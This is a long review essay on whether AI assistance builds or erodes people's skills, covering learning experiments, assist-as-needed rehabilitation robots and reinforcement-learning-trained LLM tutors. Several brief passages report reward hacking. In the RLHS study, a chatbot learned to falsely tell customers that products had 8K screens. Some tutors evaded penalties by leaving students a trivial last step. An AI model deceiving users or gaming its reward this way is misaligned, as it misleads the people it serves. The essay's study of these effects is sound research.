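The chess players already knew that they relied too much on the button, yet they pressed it more often as the weeks went by. Telling people about their habits may have worked better in the fraction experiment because of the timing. Participants saw a specific account of what they had just done right before they had to decide again, whereas general knowledge that help can be harmful is easy to set aside in a difficult chess position. A less encouraging possibility is that the feedback worked because it was new. The experiment had ten practice problems, and people may stop reading such messages long before the end of a 12-week course, let alone a year of code reviews.

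Advice on what to ask for has had less clear results. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested an assistant that coaches people to seek more specific help while they solve problems. The coached group's knowledge scores rose by 1.9 points and the comparison group's by 1.2, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Having the assistant alone did no clear harm in the experiment by Maier and colleagues. Fewer than 40% of the people in that group ever asked for a full answer, while most assistant users in the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues mainly wanted answers. Having to ask explicitly may have put some people off. Participants also knew from the start that they would face a test without help. But with about 140 people in each group, the Maier experiment could easily have missed a loss as large as the six points Liu and colleagues found.

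### How people talk to an assistant

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, let people use an assistant as they liked and looked at which habits were associated with better play later. They first studied 139 people playing Connect Four, then tested whether the same patterns held for 111 people playing the board game Othello.

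The Othello players started from a late position and finished one game with a chat assistant, to which they had to send at least five messages. They then finished two similar games alone. The assistant was built on GPT-5.5, and the researchers gave it the best next move each time so it could always answer. Any differences in the help people received came mostly from how they asked.

People who more often put their own reasoning into their messages did better in the later, unassisted games (a correlation of 0.36), while those who more often asked for the next move did worse (−0.22). In the game with the assistant, asking for moves went with higher scores, and explaining one's reasoning made no difference. People who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without it, so a manager who selected players by their assisted scores would have missed many of those who played best on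 their own.

One conversation suggests why explaining might help. A player proposed a square because it would capture the most discs, and the assistant warned that this would let the opponent take a corner. The player objected that the opponent couldn't reach the corner. The assistant traced the diagonal line that made it possible, and the player realised that diagonals counted. If the player had only asked where to move, the misunderstanding would probably have remained. This player was among the four highest scorers in the later games. Another of the four had never asked for a move, lost the assisted game badly, and complained that the assistant was not helpful. If developers rely on user ratings, they could remove the behaviour that was helping users learn.

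But the study can't show that explaining one's reasoning causes better play, because people chose how to talk. Someone who thinks carefully about the board will probably have more reasoning to share and also play better alone. Li and colleagues tried to account for this with three measures taken before the assistant was available, including whether the player's first move was correct, and the association remained. But they point out that those measures barely predicted later scores even among people who never had an assistant, so they are a poor guide to who was a good player to begin with.

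The study also had 100 people play all three games without AI. On average, the people who had used the assistant did no better than this group in the later games. Those who explained their reasoning in at least 40% of their messages finished with 1.78 more discs per game, out of 64. Li and colleagues interpret this as a gain over playing unassisted, but that comparison is unfair. The group without AI presumably also included careful thinkers who might have done just as well, but nobody could identify them because they had no conversations to analyse.

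In a separate test, the researchers reworded some of the players' messages and gave them to the assistant again. The assistant was more likely to name a move when the new message requested one, and more likely to describe the board when the message asked why the last move had gone wrong. People can therefore change the kind of help they get by changing how they ask. To test whether this also changes what they remember, researchers could require a randomly chosen half of users to state their own idea before the assistant replies. The guided tutor in the Turkish trial nearly required this by asking students for their work first, and its users did no better on the exam than the controls.

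### Trials in which people gained from AI help

That result is typical of attempts to make AI help less harmful. Students with the guided tutor scored about as well as students with a textbook, and people who got feedback on how they used the assistant scored about as well as people without one. Maier and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of programming studies, in which generative AI made people more productive while they had it but had no significant effect on learning. An assistant designed to stop people from skipping practice can bring them back to the level they would have reached by practising without it, but it has to add something more to raise them above that level.

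Some trials do report gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised one of four areas of mathematics. Those who could ask for hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for a control group. These hints were complete worked solutions, which is some evidence against the idea that assistants should always withhold the answer. People who want to learn can study a worked solution because it shows the method as well as the result.

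This comparison made it easy to show a benefit, though. According to PsyPost's *AI math tutor ChatGPT can be as effective as human help*, the control group found out whether their answers were right and could ask for the correct answer, but got no explanation. The final test also reused the questions from the first one. The control group in Turkey was harder to outperform, because a teacher had just reviewed the topic and the students had their textbooks and notes.

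A physics tutor at Harvard was tested against a stronger alternative, a class taught by active learning, in which students work on problems during the lesson. Maier and colleagues describe the tutor as outperforming the class. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that its developers told it to keep its messages to a few sentences, give away only one step at a time, and encourage students to try for themselves before it revealed the answer. They also gave it an answer key. These instructions are much like those for the tutor in Turkey, so they are unlikely to explain why only the Harvard tutor beat its comparison group. A more likely reason is that the Harvard tutor replaced a lesson, where everyone has to move at the same speed, while the Turkish tutor was added to one.

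The effect of help also depends on who gets it. In the other experiment reported in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, students had to use a system that recommended material. Low achievers performed 0.67 standard deviations better with AI-written hints on how to approach the problems, but high achievers did not gain and became worse at managing their own learning. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who could use AI to study a new topic also did better than those who could not, and most of them had asked it to explain things.

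The chess players in both conditions learned more than club members outside the study. But that comparison was not randomised, and the platform gave its users extra games, feedback and money as well as AI tips.

In most of these cases, the AI explained something that the comparison group had to work out alone, or taught people at their own pace. None of the trials directly tested whether this caused the gains, but it would explain why gains are hard to find when the alternative is already good. It also means that the same assistant could help junior reviewers at one company and not at another. Juniors who otherwise learn only that someone has rejected their change would probably gain from an assistant that explains the bug they missed. If a senior colleague already goes through each missed bug with them, the assistant would have to explain the bugs better than the colleague does to help.

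## Robots and control software that reduce their help as the person improves

The guided tutor in the Turkish trial followed the same instructions in the last session as in the first. By contrast, a physiotherapist teaching someone to walk again may lift the weak leg through every step at first, later only steady it, and finally let go. Rehabilitation researchers call this assist-as-needed, which means giving the least help that lets the person succeed and reducing it as the person improves. Engineers who build it into robots have to specify exactly how fast the help should fade.

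### How patients let the robot do the work

A rehabilitation robot is typically a motorised brace or handle that moves a patient's arm or leg. Many early models pulled the limb along a fixed path even if the patient made no effort. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) reports that people with partial spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy walking in a stiff robot of this kind than in therapy where a person moved their legs by hand. It also reports that stroke patients practising reaching with a gentler robot, which could adapt its help, gradually pushed less and let the robot do more of the lifting.

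This is slacking, which Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, defines as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small. Unlike learned non-use, slacking requires no early failure, and the patient keeps practising with the weak arm. It is also harder to notice than the skipped problems in the fraction experiments, because the hand still reaches the target.

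Some engineers tried to keep patients from being passive by having the robot wait until the patient started a movement. But a patient can trigger the robot with a small push and then let it do the rest.

Therapists still have good reasons to help. A patient who stumbles on a treadmill may get hurt, and help allows more repetitions in an hour. It also motivates patients to continue. One stroke patient asked Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer's group, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" But besides causing slacking, guiding a movement changes the task. The person practises moving with a robot and has less need to work out how to move without one.

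### Deriving the rule

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, worked out mathematically how much a robot should help. They temporarily impaired healthy people with a robot that pushed the left lower leg upward as the leg swung forward, making the foot rise too high. The same robot could help by cancelling part of its push.

People adapt to such a push by learning to press down against it. Emken and colleagues describe this learning from one step to the next:

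- person's next force = f_H × person's last force − g_H × last error

The error is how far the foot was above or below its target height, g_H is how strongly the person reacts to it, and f_H is the fraction of the last force that the person carries over to the next step. If f_H is 0.76 and the last step had no error, the person presses only 76% as hard on the next one, so the equation includes slacking.

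The leg behaves roughly like a spring with stiffness K, so the error equals the sum of three forces (the upward push, the person's force and the robot's help) divided by K. The robot chooses its next force to minimise a cost:

- cost = ½ × (next error)² + ½ × λ × (robot's next force)²

The weight λ sets the price of the robot's force. If force were free, the robot would simply remove the whole error. At the minimum, a little more force would reduce the first part of the cost exactly as much as it increased the second. Because one extra unit of force changes the error by 1/K, this happens when

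- robot's next force = −(next error) / (λK)

The minus sign means that the robot pushes against the error. The next error hasn't happened yet, so the robot has to predict it from the three forces. Substituting them and rearranging gives

- robot's next force = −(upward push + person's next force) / (λK² + 1)

The person's force is negative when they press down, so the sum in brackets is the part of the push that they will leave uncancelled. The robot removes a fixed share of that remainder. It predicts the person's next force with the learning equation above, and it works out their last force from the last error and its own last force. The robot's last force therefore enters its new rule, multiplied by

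- f_R = f_H / (λK² + 1)

The fraction f_R is how much of its force the robot carries over from one step to the next, and f_H is the same fraction for the person. The rest of the robot's rule mainly corrects the last error. For example, if f_H = 0.9 and λK² = 0.25, then f_R = 0.9 / 1.25 = 0.72. After five steps without error, the robot's force would fall to 19% of its starting value and the person's to 59%.

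Emken and colleagues had measured averages of K = 3.0 newtons per centimetre and f_H = 0.76 in an earlier group of walkers. With these values and λ = 0.1, f_R is about 0.40. They chose λ by simulation, where lower values produced a robot that never reduced its help and higher values allowed large errors.

Since λ and K² are positive, f_R is always smaller than f_H, so the robot's help fades faster than the person's effort. If the person instead reduced their force by 24% after each good step and the robot reduced its force by only 10%, the robot would come to carry more of the load. This would keep the errors small, so the person would have no reason to press harder. When the robot reduces its force faster than the person does, the foot starts to rise again, and the person can learn from that error.

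### The test on ten walkers

Emken and colleagues tested the rule on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill, with an upward push of about 6% of body weight. Without help, the walkers stepped much too high at first and returned toward normal over tens of steps. When the researchers then switched off the push without warning, the walkers kept pressing down and made a new error. The size of this after-effect shows how much a person has learned.

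| Robot's rule | People | Help from the robot | After-effect, compared with learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 10 | Fell, but never to zero | Somewhat smaller, possibly by chance (p = 0.30) |
| Rule that ignores normal variation | 10 | Faded to zero | No significant difference |
| Help that fades too slowly (f_R = 0.90) | 4 | Settled at 62% to 117% of the push | Significantly smaller |

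The walkers made much smaller errors at the start when they had help. The help never disappeared under the basic rule, partly because nobody takes identical steps and the robot reacted to every small variation. Emken and colleagues then made the robot largely ignore errors within three standard deviations of each person's normal variation, or about four centimetres on average. The help then faded to zero and returned briefly when someone neared the edge of that range.

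The last row supports the claim about fading speed, but it comes from only four people and one value of f_R. For two of the four, the robot cancelled nearly all of the push or more than all of it, so they had nothing to learn.

Even the best version of assist-as-needed taught people no more than practising alone did. Emken and colleagues acknowledge that it may also slow learning, because people face the full difficulty only gradually. They suggest making errors larger to speed up learning where mistakes are harmless. The benefit of assist-as-needed is that people can learn without big mistakes, which matters more to someone who might fall than to a student doing fractions.

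The experiment also tested healthy people, who adapted within minutes. Patients in rehabilitation need months and may have weakness, spasms and poor sensation, which the equations leave out.

A robot that responds only to errors can also hide a patient's slacking, because it helps more when the patient does less, and the errors stay small. In *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, Kim, Moon and Choi (2026) gave three control programs the same artificial signal, in which a person's contribution fell for ten seconds to 45% of what the task required. A standard error-based program raised its help almost at once and hid the drop. Their own program made the drop visible because it uses force sensors to track the person's contribution separately. But it also responded by helping more, so the test did not show that it could prevent slacking. The evidence comes from one healthy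 participant and an artificial signal.

### What trials with patients found

If slacking limits recovery, robots that can do all the work should produce worse results than therapists who limit their help. Hornby, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Enhanced gait-related improvements after therapist- versus robotic-assisted locomotor training*, compared the two approaches in 48 people who could walk, but with difficulty, long after a stroke. Each participant had twelve half-hour treadmill sessions. Some wore a robotic brace that guided both legs evenly, while the others had a therapist who helped only as needed. The patients helped by a therapist gained more walking speed and spent longer standing on the weak leg during each step.

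*Multicenter randomized clinical trial evaluating the effectiveness of the Lokomat* (Hidler, Nichols and colleagues, 2009) reported a similar result with an early version of the Lokomat, a widely used pair of motorised leg braces. Over eight weeks, walking speed rose by about 0.12 metres per second with the robot and 0.25 with therapists. The physiotherapy database PEDro rates the trial 5 out of 10, partly because the assessors knew which treatment each patient had received. Three of the researchers also worked on the trial by Hornby and colleagues, so the two results aren't fully independent.

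Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the comparison. One is the Lokomat trial. In the other, a machine moved patients' wrists for them, while the comparison group used a robot driven by signals from their own muscles. The trial by Hornby and colleagues brings the total to at least three, and in all three the robot could move patients who made no effort. That is consistent with slacking, but therapists also differ from robots in other ways, such as talking to patients and varying what they do.

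Other trials favour the robot. In *Robotic versus Conventional Overground Gait Training in Subacute Stroke Survivors* (2023), patients who trained with robots improved their walking speed about twice as much as those in conventional training. *Robot-assisted training for post-stroke lower-limb dysfunction* (2026) summarises five earlier reviews that measured walking speed, four of which found a significant advantage for robots. In one, the advantage was only 0.05 metres per second. The quality of the evidence ranged from moderate to very low.

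In the British trial *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 770 stroke patients with moderate or severe arm problems to three groups. One group trained on the MIT-Manus robot for 45 minutes, three times a week, for 12 weeks. Another spent the same amount of time practising everyday tasks with a therapist, and the third received only usual care. Success meant improving by three to six points, depending on initial severity, on a 57-point test of arm function.

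| Group | Success at three months | Average cost over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Robot training | 44% | £5,387 |
| Practice of everyday tasks | 50% | £4,451 |
| Usual care | 42% | £3,785 |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. Compared with usual care, the robot improved basic movement by 2.8 points on the 66-point Fugl-Meyer scale, but patients couldn't do noticeably more with the arm. At three months, they managed daily activities slightly less well than patients who had practised everyday tasks.

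The MIT-Manus adjusted its help to each patient's needs, so a fixed level of help can't explain the disappointing result. Rodgers and colleagues suggest that patients trained isolated movements, without gripping or pinching, and may have had too little guidance on using their gains at home. Taub's group designed the transfer package to help patients carry gains from training into daily life. A programmer with the same problem would get better at an assistant's debugging exercises but no better at reviewing real changes.

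RATULS did not compare adaptive help with fixed help. Smaller studies have made this comparison, but they looked mainly at how active patients were. *Patient-cooperative control increases active participation of individuals with SCI* (Duschau-Wicke, Caprez and Riener, 2010) tested eleven people with partial spinal cord injuries as they walked in a Lokomat under different kinds of control, and found that they participated more under cooperative control. A four-week pilot, *Feasibility and effects of patient-cooperative robot-aided gait training* (2012), also found that patients were more active but did not establish whether they recovered better. Adaptive robots probably reduce slacking, but there is little evidence that this leads to more recovery.

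Reinkensmeyer, who has worked on these robots for 35 years, writes that robotic therapy reduces impairment modestly on average, and estimates that roughly 30% of patients benefit by a clinically significant amount. He considers preventing slacking essential, and sees the mitt in constraint-induced movement therapy as another way to stop people from avoiding effort. But he gives equal attention to how much patients practise and to differences between patients. In his group's research, people who could not sense the position of their fingers did not benefit from intensive robotic hand training. He suspects that their brains lacked a signal of which attempts had worked. A code reviewer who never finds out which bugs they missed lacks similar feedback, however well the assistant gradually reduces its help.

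### Proximal State Nudging

A robot can also influence which problems the learner faces. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that shares control of a vehicle with a learner and steers them toward situations they seem ready to learn from. The name refers to psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

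Ordinary shared control blends the learner's steering with an expert program's. If the program's share, α, is 0.8, the car mostly goes where the program would steer it. The learner may then mistake the program's corrections for their own good driving.

Proximal State Nudging first estimates how much help would matter in each state, meaning each combination of position, direction and speed:

- φ(state) = expected score with help − expected score without help

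The software rescales φ to lie between 0 and 1. It is low where the learner already does well alone, and also where the situation is so hard that help makes little difference. The software then considers several short paths ahead and gives each one a score:

- J(path) = w₁ × average φ along the path + w₂ × R(path)

R is the reward for doing the task well, such as driving fast, and both weights were 0.5. The software takes the first action on the highest-scoring path, then plans again. Suppose a safe line through a bend has an R of 0.9 and an average φ of 0.2, while a wider line has an R of 0.6 and an average φ of 0.7. The safe line scores 0.55 and the wider one 0.65, so the software nudges the driver toward the wider line.

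It also reduces its share of the control to α × (1 − φ). When α is 0.8, that share is 0.64 where φ is 0.2 and 0.24 where φ is 0.7. The learner therefore gets the least help where help would improve performance most. This gives them something to learn but also makes mistakes more likely.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Proximal State Nudging on 60 people in a driving simulator. Half drove a racing circuit and half practised parallel parking. Everyone drove alone, then practised with the method, with ordinary shared control or by themselves, and then drove alone again. For each task, ten people did each kind of practice.

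| Outcome of Proximal State Nudging | Compared with ordinary shared control | Compared with solo practice |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: improvement in lap time | About 5 times as large | Smaller |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Similar | Less than half |
| Parking: improvement from an unfamiliar starting angle | More than 7 times as large | Larger |
| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Less than 60% |

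The sevenfold gain is the best of several results and applies only to parking from an unpractised angle. From the familiar angle, the differences were mostly too small to rule out chance. A ratio can also be large because the comparison group barely improved. Solo practice still improved lap times the most, though drivers who had practised with Proximal State Nudging drove more smoothly and more like an expert.

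The results are still encouraging because learners got much of the benefit of practising alone with far fewer crashes. But they practised for only two laps or four parking attempts, and Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether the gains lasted.

The software also did not adjust to each person's progress. The researchers estimated φ beforehand from other novices, including 17 who made 272 parking attempts, and kept it fixed during the experiment. They did update φ in simulations where the "students" were learning programs, and these programs learned to land a simulated spacecraft better than programs given other kinds of help or none. Testing whether updating φ also helps people would require a longer training period.

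A large φ means that help raises the score, but the learner may not be about to improve. For example, an expert program might save a novice from a skid that the novice would need months to learn to handle. The method assumes that when help raises the score, the learner is usually about to improve. The experiments tested the method as a whole and did not check that assumption separately.

### What carries over to conversation

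Developers of chat assistants could use the same basic pattern, reducing help by default and restoring it only after a clear failure. A code review assistant might explain one bug fully, point only to the right file when a similar bug comes up, and later say only that the code has a bug.

They could also estimate φ for different kinds of bug. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of off-by-one errors alone and 95% with the assistant, but 40% of wrong interpolation methods alone and 80% with it. The gap is larger for interpolation, so reviewers should probably practise on that. The assistant would then be helping least with the bugs where it is most useful, so the practice should use old changes whose bugs have already been fixed.

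The equations themselves can't be used for a chatbot, because they require measurements that it lacks. The treadmill robot measured the foot's height on every step and compared it with a target. A code reviewer may review only a few changes a day, and a missed bug may surface months later or never. If the assistant missed the bug too, it can't mark the reviewer's answer wrong. Nobody has measured f_H for code review, so a developer would not know how quickly the assistant should reduce its help.

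Effort is even harder to measure. A request for help can look the same whether the person has thought for an hour or not at all. Typed reasoning and the time before a request are clues, but someone can paste in reasoning from elsewhere or leave the window open while doing something else. An assistant that assessed its user by the finished work would have the weakness that Kim and colleagues found in error-based robots, because its own contribution would hide the user's slacking.

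Help in conversation is also hard to give in part. A robot can supply 40% of the force needed to move a leg, but once an assistant has named the faulty line of code, the reviewer has nothing left to find. Srivastava and colleagues suggest extending their method to programming by offering a whole function, a line or a single token (a word or part of one). But the size of a suggestion is a poor measure of how much thinking it replaces, since changing "<" to "<=" can be the entire answer to an off-by-one error.

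Emken and colleagues checked what people had learned by switching off both the push and the help on a few randomly chosen steps. This method would be easier to copy. The planted errors that Gan and Gan suggest would serve the same purpose if the assistant said nothing about them until the reviewer had given a verdict. Each check would take a few minutes and directly measure the errors the reviewer makes without help. Developers would need that measurement before they could reward a language model for restoring a skill.

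## Training language models to restore skills

Developers already train assistants on human feedback, but it mostly reflects whether someone liked a reply. Users or paid raters compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes replies that the second model scores highly more common. An assistant that restores skills would need to be rewarded for how well the person later works without it.

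### Why approval favours complete answers

People usually rate a reply as soon as the conversation ends. If the assistant named the faulty line of code, the reviewer has already seen the benefit, but the lost practice may not matter for months. If it asked a question instead, the reviewer notices the delay and annoyance before any gain in skill. Collecting ratings at the end of a course might not solve this, because the students in the Turkish trial who learned less with the unrestricted chatbot did not realise it.

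*RLHS* (2025) shows how far users' approval of an assistant can diverge from its benefit to them. Liang, Hu and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from simulated customers. When a customer wanted an 8K screen and no product had one, the chatbot learned to claim that two did. During training, satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell, until the customers would have done better to buy nothing. When customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and value rose. The equivalent for teaching would be to show raters how the user did on a later test, but a conversation's effect on someone's skill is much harder to simulate than whether a screen has 8K resolution.

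Some evidence comes from real users too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or making personal decisions for them. This bears on teaching only indirectly, because Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as harmful in itself. They also acknowledge that people may simply want to defer to the assistant. Fitting the assistant to each user's taste would not solve the problem. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which presents a method for doing this, warns that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best.

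### Why later performance is hard to reward

If a model is rewarded for how well a person later performs without help, the reward comes weeks or months after the conversation. By then the person has had hundreds of other conversations and has practised in other ways, so it is hard to know which reply helped.

Training a model to restore skills also requires testing users without help, because work done with help is a misleading measure of their skill. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, most people could get help during the middle period. Predictions based on their performance in that period were 0.22 correct objects a minute too high for those who had used help and 0.15 too low for those who had not. Training an assistant on these predictions would reward it for its own work as if that work showed the user's skill.

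One person's test result is also very noisy. Suppose a certain kind of hint raises the share of people who can find a planted bug a month later from 60% to 65%. With one bug per person, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reinforcement learning makes thousands of such comparisons. A common method has the model hold eight conversations about the same problem with the same student, then reinforces what the model did in the better ones. This wouldn't work with a real person, who would remember the earlier conversations.

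Quicker signals exist, but they are only proxies. Proximal State Nudging, the driving software by Srivastava and colleagues, estimates what a person is ready to learn from the gap between their performance with and without help. Li and colleagues found that people who explained their reasoning to an assistant later played better alone, but nobody has shown that prompting people to explain more improves their play. Most researchers have therefore replaced the person with another language model.

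### Training a tutor on a simulated student

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) presents TutorRL, a system in which one small language model tutors another on math problems. The student model solves each problem between 1% and 60% of the time without help. The two models exchange up to 16 messages about a problem. The student then tries the same problem several times with the whole conversation in view, and the solve rate is the share of those attempts that are correct.

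A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful. It considers each question twice, and the tutor passes only if all four verdicts are favourable. The reward is then

- solve rate, if the tutor passes
- solve rate − λ, if it fails

The penalty λ sets how much of the student's success rate the tutor will give up to teach instead of giving the answer. Suppose the student solves the problem 90% of the time after hearing the answer and 40% of the time after good hints. With λ at 0.25, the reward is 0.65 for giving the answer and 0.40 for hinting, so the tutor learns to give the answer. Raising λ to 0.75 cuts the reward for giving the answer to 0.15, so the tutor learns to hint.

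Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems. The last column shows an automated score for teaching quality, which they did not use in training.

| Penalty λ | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
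| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

The penalty works, though unevenly. When λ is above 1, a tutor that fails can't earn a higher reward than one that passes, because the solve rate can't exceed 1. Yet the tutor trained with λ = 1.25 still gave away the solution in 15% of conversations. It may not have finished learning, or the judge used in training may have missed some giveaways that the different judge used in the test caught. Tutors trained with low penalties also got around the instructions, for example by leaving the student a last step like "2+3=?".

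*PEARL* (2026) points out that when a tutor is trained on a weighted sum of scores for several aims, the aim whose scores vary most can dominate, whatever weights the developers intended.

Better teaching probably reduces the student's success by much less than it appears to in the table. With no penalty, the student usually had the solution in front of it when it took the test, so the 36-point rise largely measures copying. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning requires a delayed test on different problems.

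*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) optimizes for an even shorter-term outcome. It trains a tutor to give the response most likely to make the simulated student's next reply correct, while following a rubric for good teaching.

### Hiding the tutor's words during the test

A newer method, Eduardo, removes the most obvious way to cheat. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, built 8,671 pairs of problems that need the same steps but have different numbers or a different story. The tutor helps with one problem and never sees the other. Before any tutoring, the student tries the second problem 16 times. After the conversation it tries the second problem 16 more times, but the software has replaced everything the tutor said with "(hidden)". The student sees only its own messages. If its success rate has risen, the tutor's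 basic reward is

- gain = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a student goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10, its score rises from 0.25 to 0.625. The gain is this increase divided by the room for improvement, 0.375 / 0.75, or 0.5. The division keeps easy problems from counting less than hard ones. Long messages and long hidden reasoning reduce the reward. If a judge finds that the tutor said something false or gave away the solution, the tutor gets a fixed penalty instead.

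Macina and colleagues then left out one part of the method at a time, using their smallest tutor.

| Version | Gain | Conversations that gave away the solution | Replies preferred to a human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No penalty for falsehoods or giving away the solution | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words visible during the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

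The preferences in the last column come from an automated judge. The 13% figure is unreliable because 40% of that tutor's conversations ran out of space before they finished. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences mean little.

The gain hardly changes from row to row, even though one tutor gave away the solution twice as often as another. Hiding the tutor's words makes giving away the solution useless but doesn't penalize it, and Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". A student can also copy the tutor's method into its own message, where the software doesn't hide it. For this student, copying out a solution is as good as working it out. That probably isn't true for people, because the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who typed out the assistant's code learned no more than those who pasted it.

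The simulated student's network stays fixed throughout, so it does not learn in the ordinary sense. It improves only because it can reread what it wrote, which makes the final test closer to an open-notes exam than to a test of memory.

Training also changed how the tutor taught. In the largest model, explanations fell from 19% of the tutor's moves to 4%, as expected given the penalty for handing over the solution. Requests for the student to justify something rose from 9% to 22%, although the reward did not directly encourage them. But requests for the student to work independently fell to 0%. Each training episode covered only one problem, so letting the student try the next one alone could never earn a reward. This is a serious omission for an assistant meant to restore skills, because assist-as-needed depends on reducing help over time. Developers could lengthen the episode to cover several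 problems and test the student only at the end.

A developer may not need to specially train a model to get a good tutor. On a benchmark called TutorMoments, the largest Eduardo model beat the general-purpose models at guiding students and at not helping too much when all of them had a plain prompt. When the prompt spelled out what good teaching meant, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the Eduardo model on guidance (both scored 0.98 out of 1) and scored higher on not helping too much (0.97 against 0.86). The guided tutor in the Turkish trial also relied on instructions alone. However, a trained tutor behaves this way without special instructions and needs much less hidden reasoning.

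### Whether people have learned from such tutors

Neither Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues nor Macina and colleagues tested their tutors on people. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *StudentSim* by having chess players judge their tutor's advice. They trained simulated players on the records of real ones, then used reinforcement learning to reward the tutor when its advice improved a simulated player's move. Eight competitive players, who did not know which tutor had written which advice, found no misleading error in 90.5% of the trained tutor's responses, compared with 75.7% before reinforcement learning. They also rated its guidance slightly higher, at 3.31 out of 5 against 2.99. The study did not test whether the advice made anyone better at chess. The reward also included a check that the advice described the board correctly, which may explain much of the gain in accuracy.

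Google trained its LearnLM model partly on people's preferences about how well it followed teaching instructions, according to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026). *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of LearnLM that Google and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in British schools. Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The difference between LearnLM and the human tutors could be zero (the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points). Human tutors also checked every LearnLM message before it was sent and changed about a quarter of them, so the trial doesn't show how LearnLM would have done alone. LearnLM's training also still rewarded a form of approval,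 because it used people's opinions of its teaching.

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 770 high-school students took a Python course with an AI tutor. A reinforcement learning algorithm that picked each student's next problem raised final exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations, apparently because students engaged more with the practice. The researchers did not personalise the chatbot itself. Likewise, when a code reviewer practises on old bugs, the choice of bugs may matter more than how the assistant phrases its hints.

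*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against relying on a judge's opinion of teaching, using models not specially trained to tutor. In the study, 2,383 people took two unaided tests modelled on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school. Between the tests, they spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. People with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and about as much as those with a human tutor. Some models that did poorly on the researchers' measures of good teaching produced gains as large as the human tutors did.

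That is a concern for tutors such as the one in *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), whose reward depends on a judge's rating of how demanding its questions are. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a tutor that got worse when it was optimized for a measure of good teaching. StudentBench also has limits, since the final test came straight after the hour and no group spent that hour practising alone. But it shows that researchers can measure gains in unaided performance among thousands of people, at least over an afternoon.

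### Empower: leaving the choices to the person

Another approach leaves part of the work to the person but doesn't try to teach them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents Empower, a method for training assistants that complete code as someone types. Such assistants often write a long block that starts well but then goes wrong, and the programmer has to find and undo the mistake. Empower trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

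Ellis and colleagues find that point by cutting a finished program at a random place and having a language model estimate how likely each following piece of text is. They add pieces for as long as the product of the probabilities stays above a threshold, then train the assistant to write exactly those pieces. In an invented example, the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40. The product is 0.90 after three pieces and 0.36 after the fourth. With a threshold of 0.80, about what Ellis and colleagues used in their simulations, the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

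Empower is named after empowerment, a mathematical quantity that measures how much knowing a person's next action helps you predict what happens later. Typing a line that anyone could have guessed adds little information, so the person has little influence at that moment, while choosing between two designs gives them a lot. Empower uses the unpredictability of the next piece of text as a rough upper limit on this influence.

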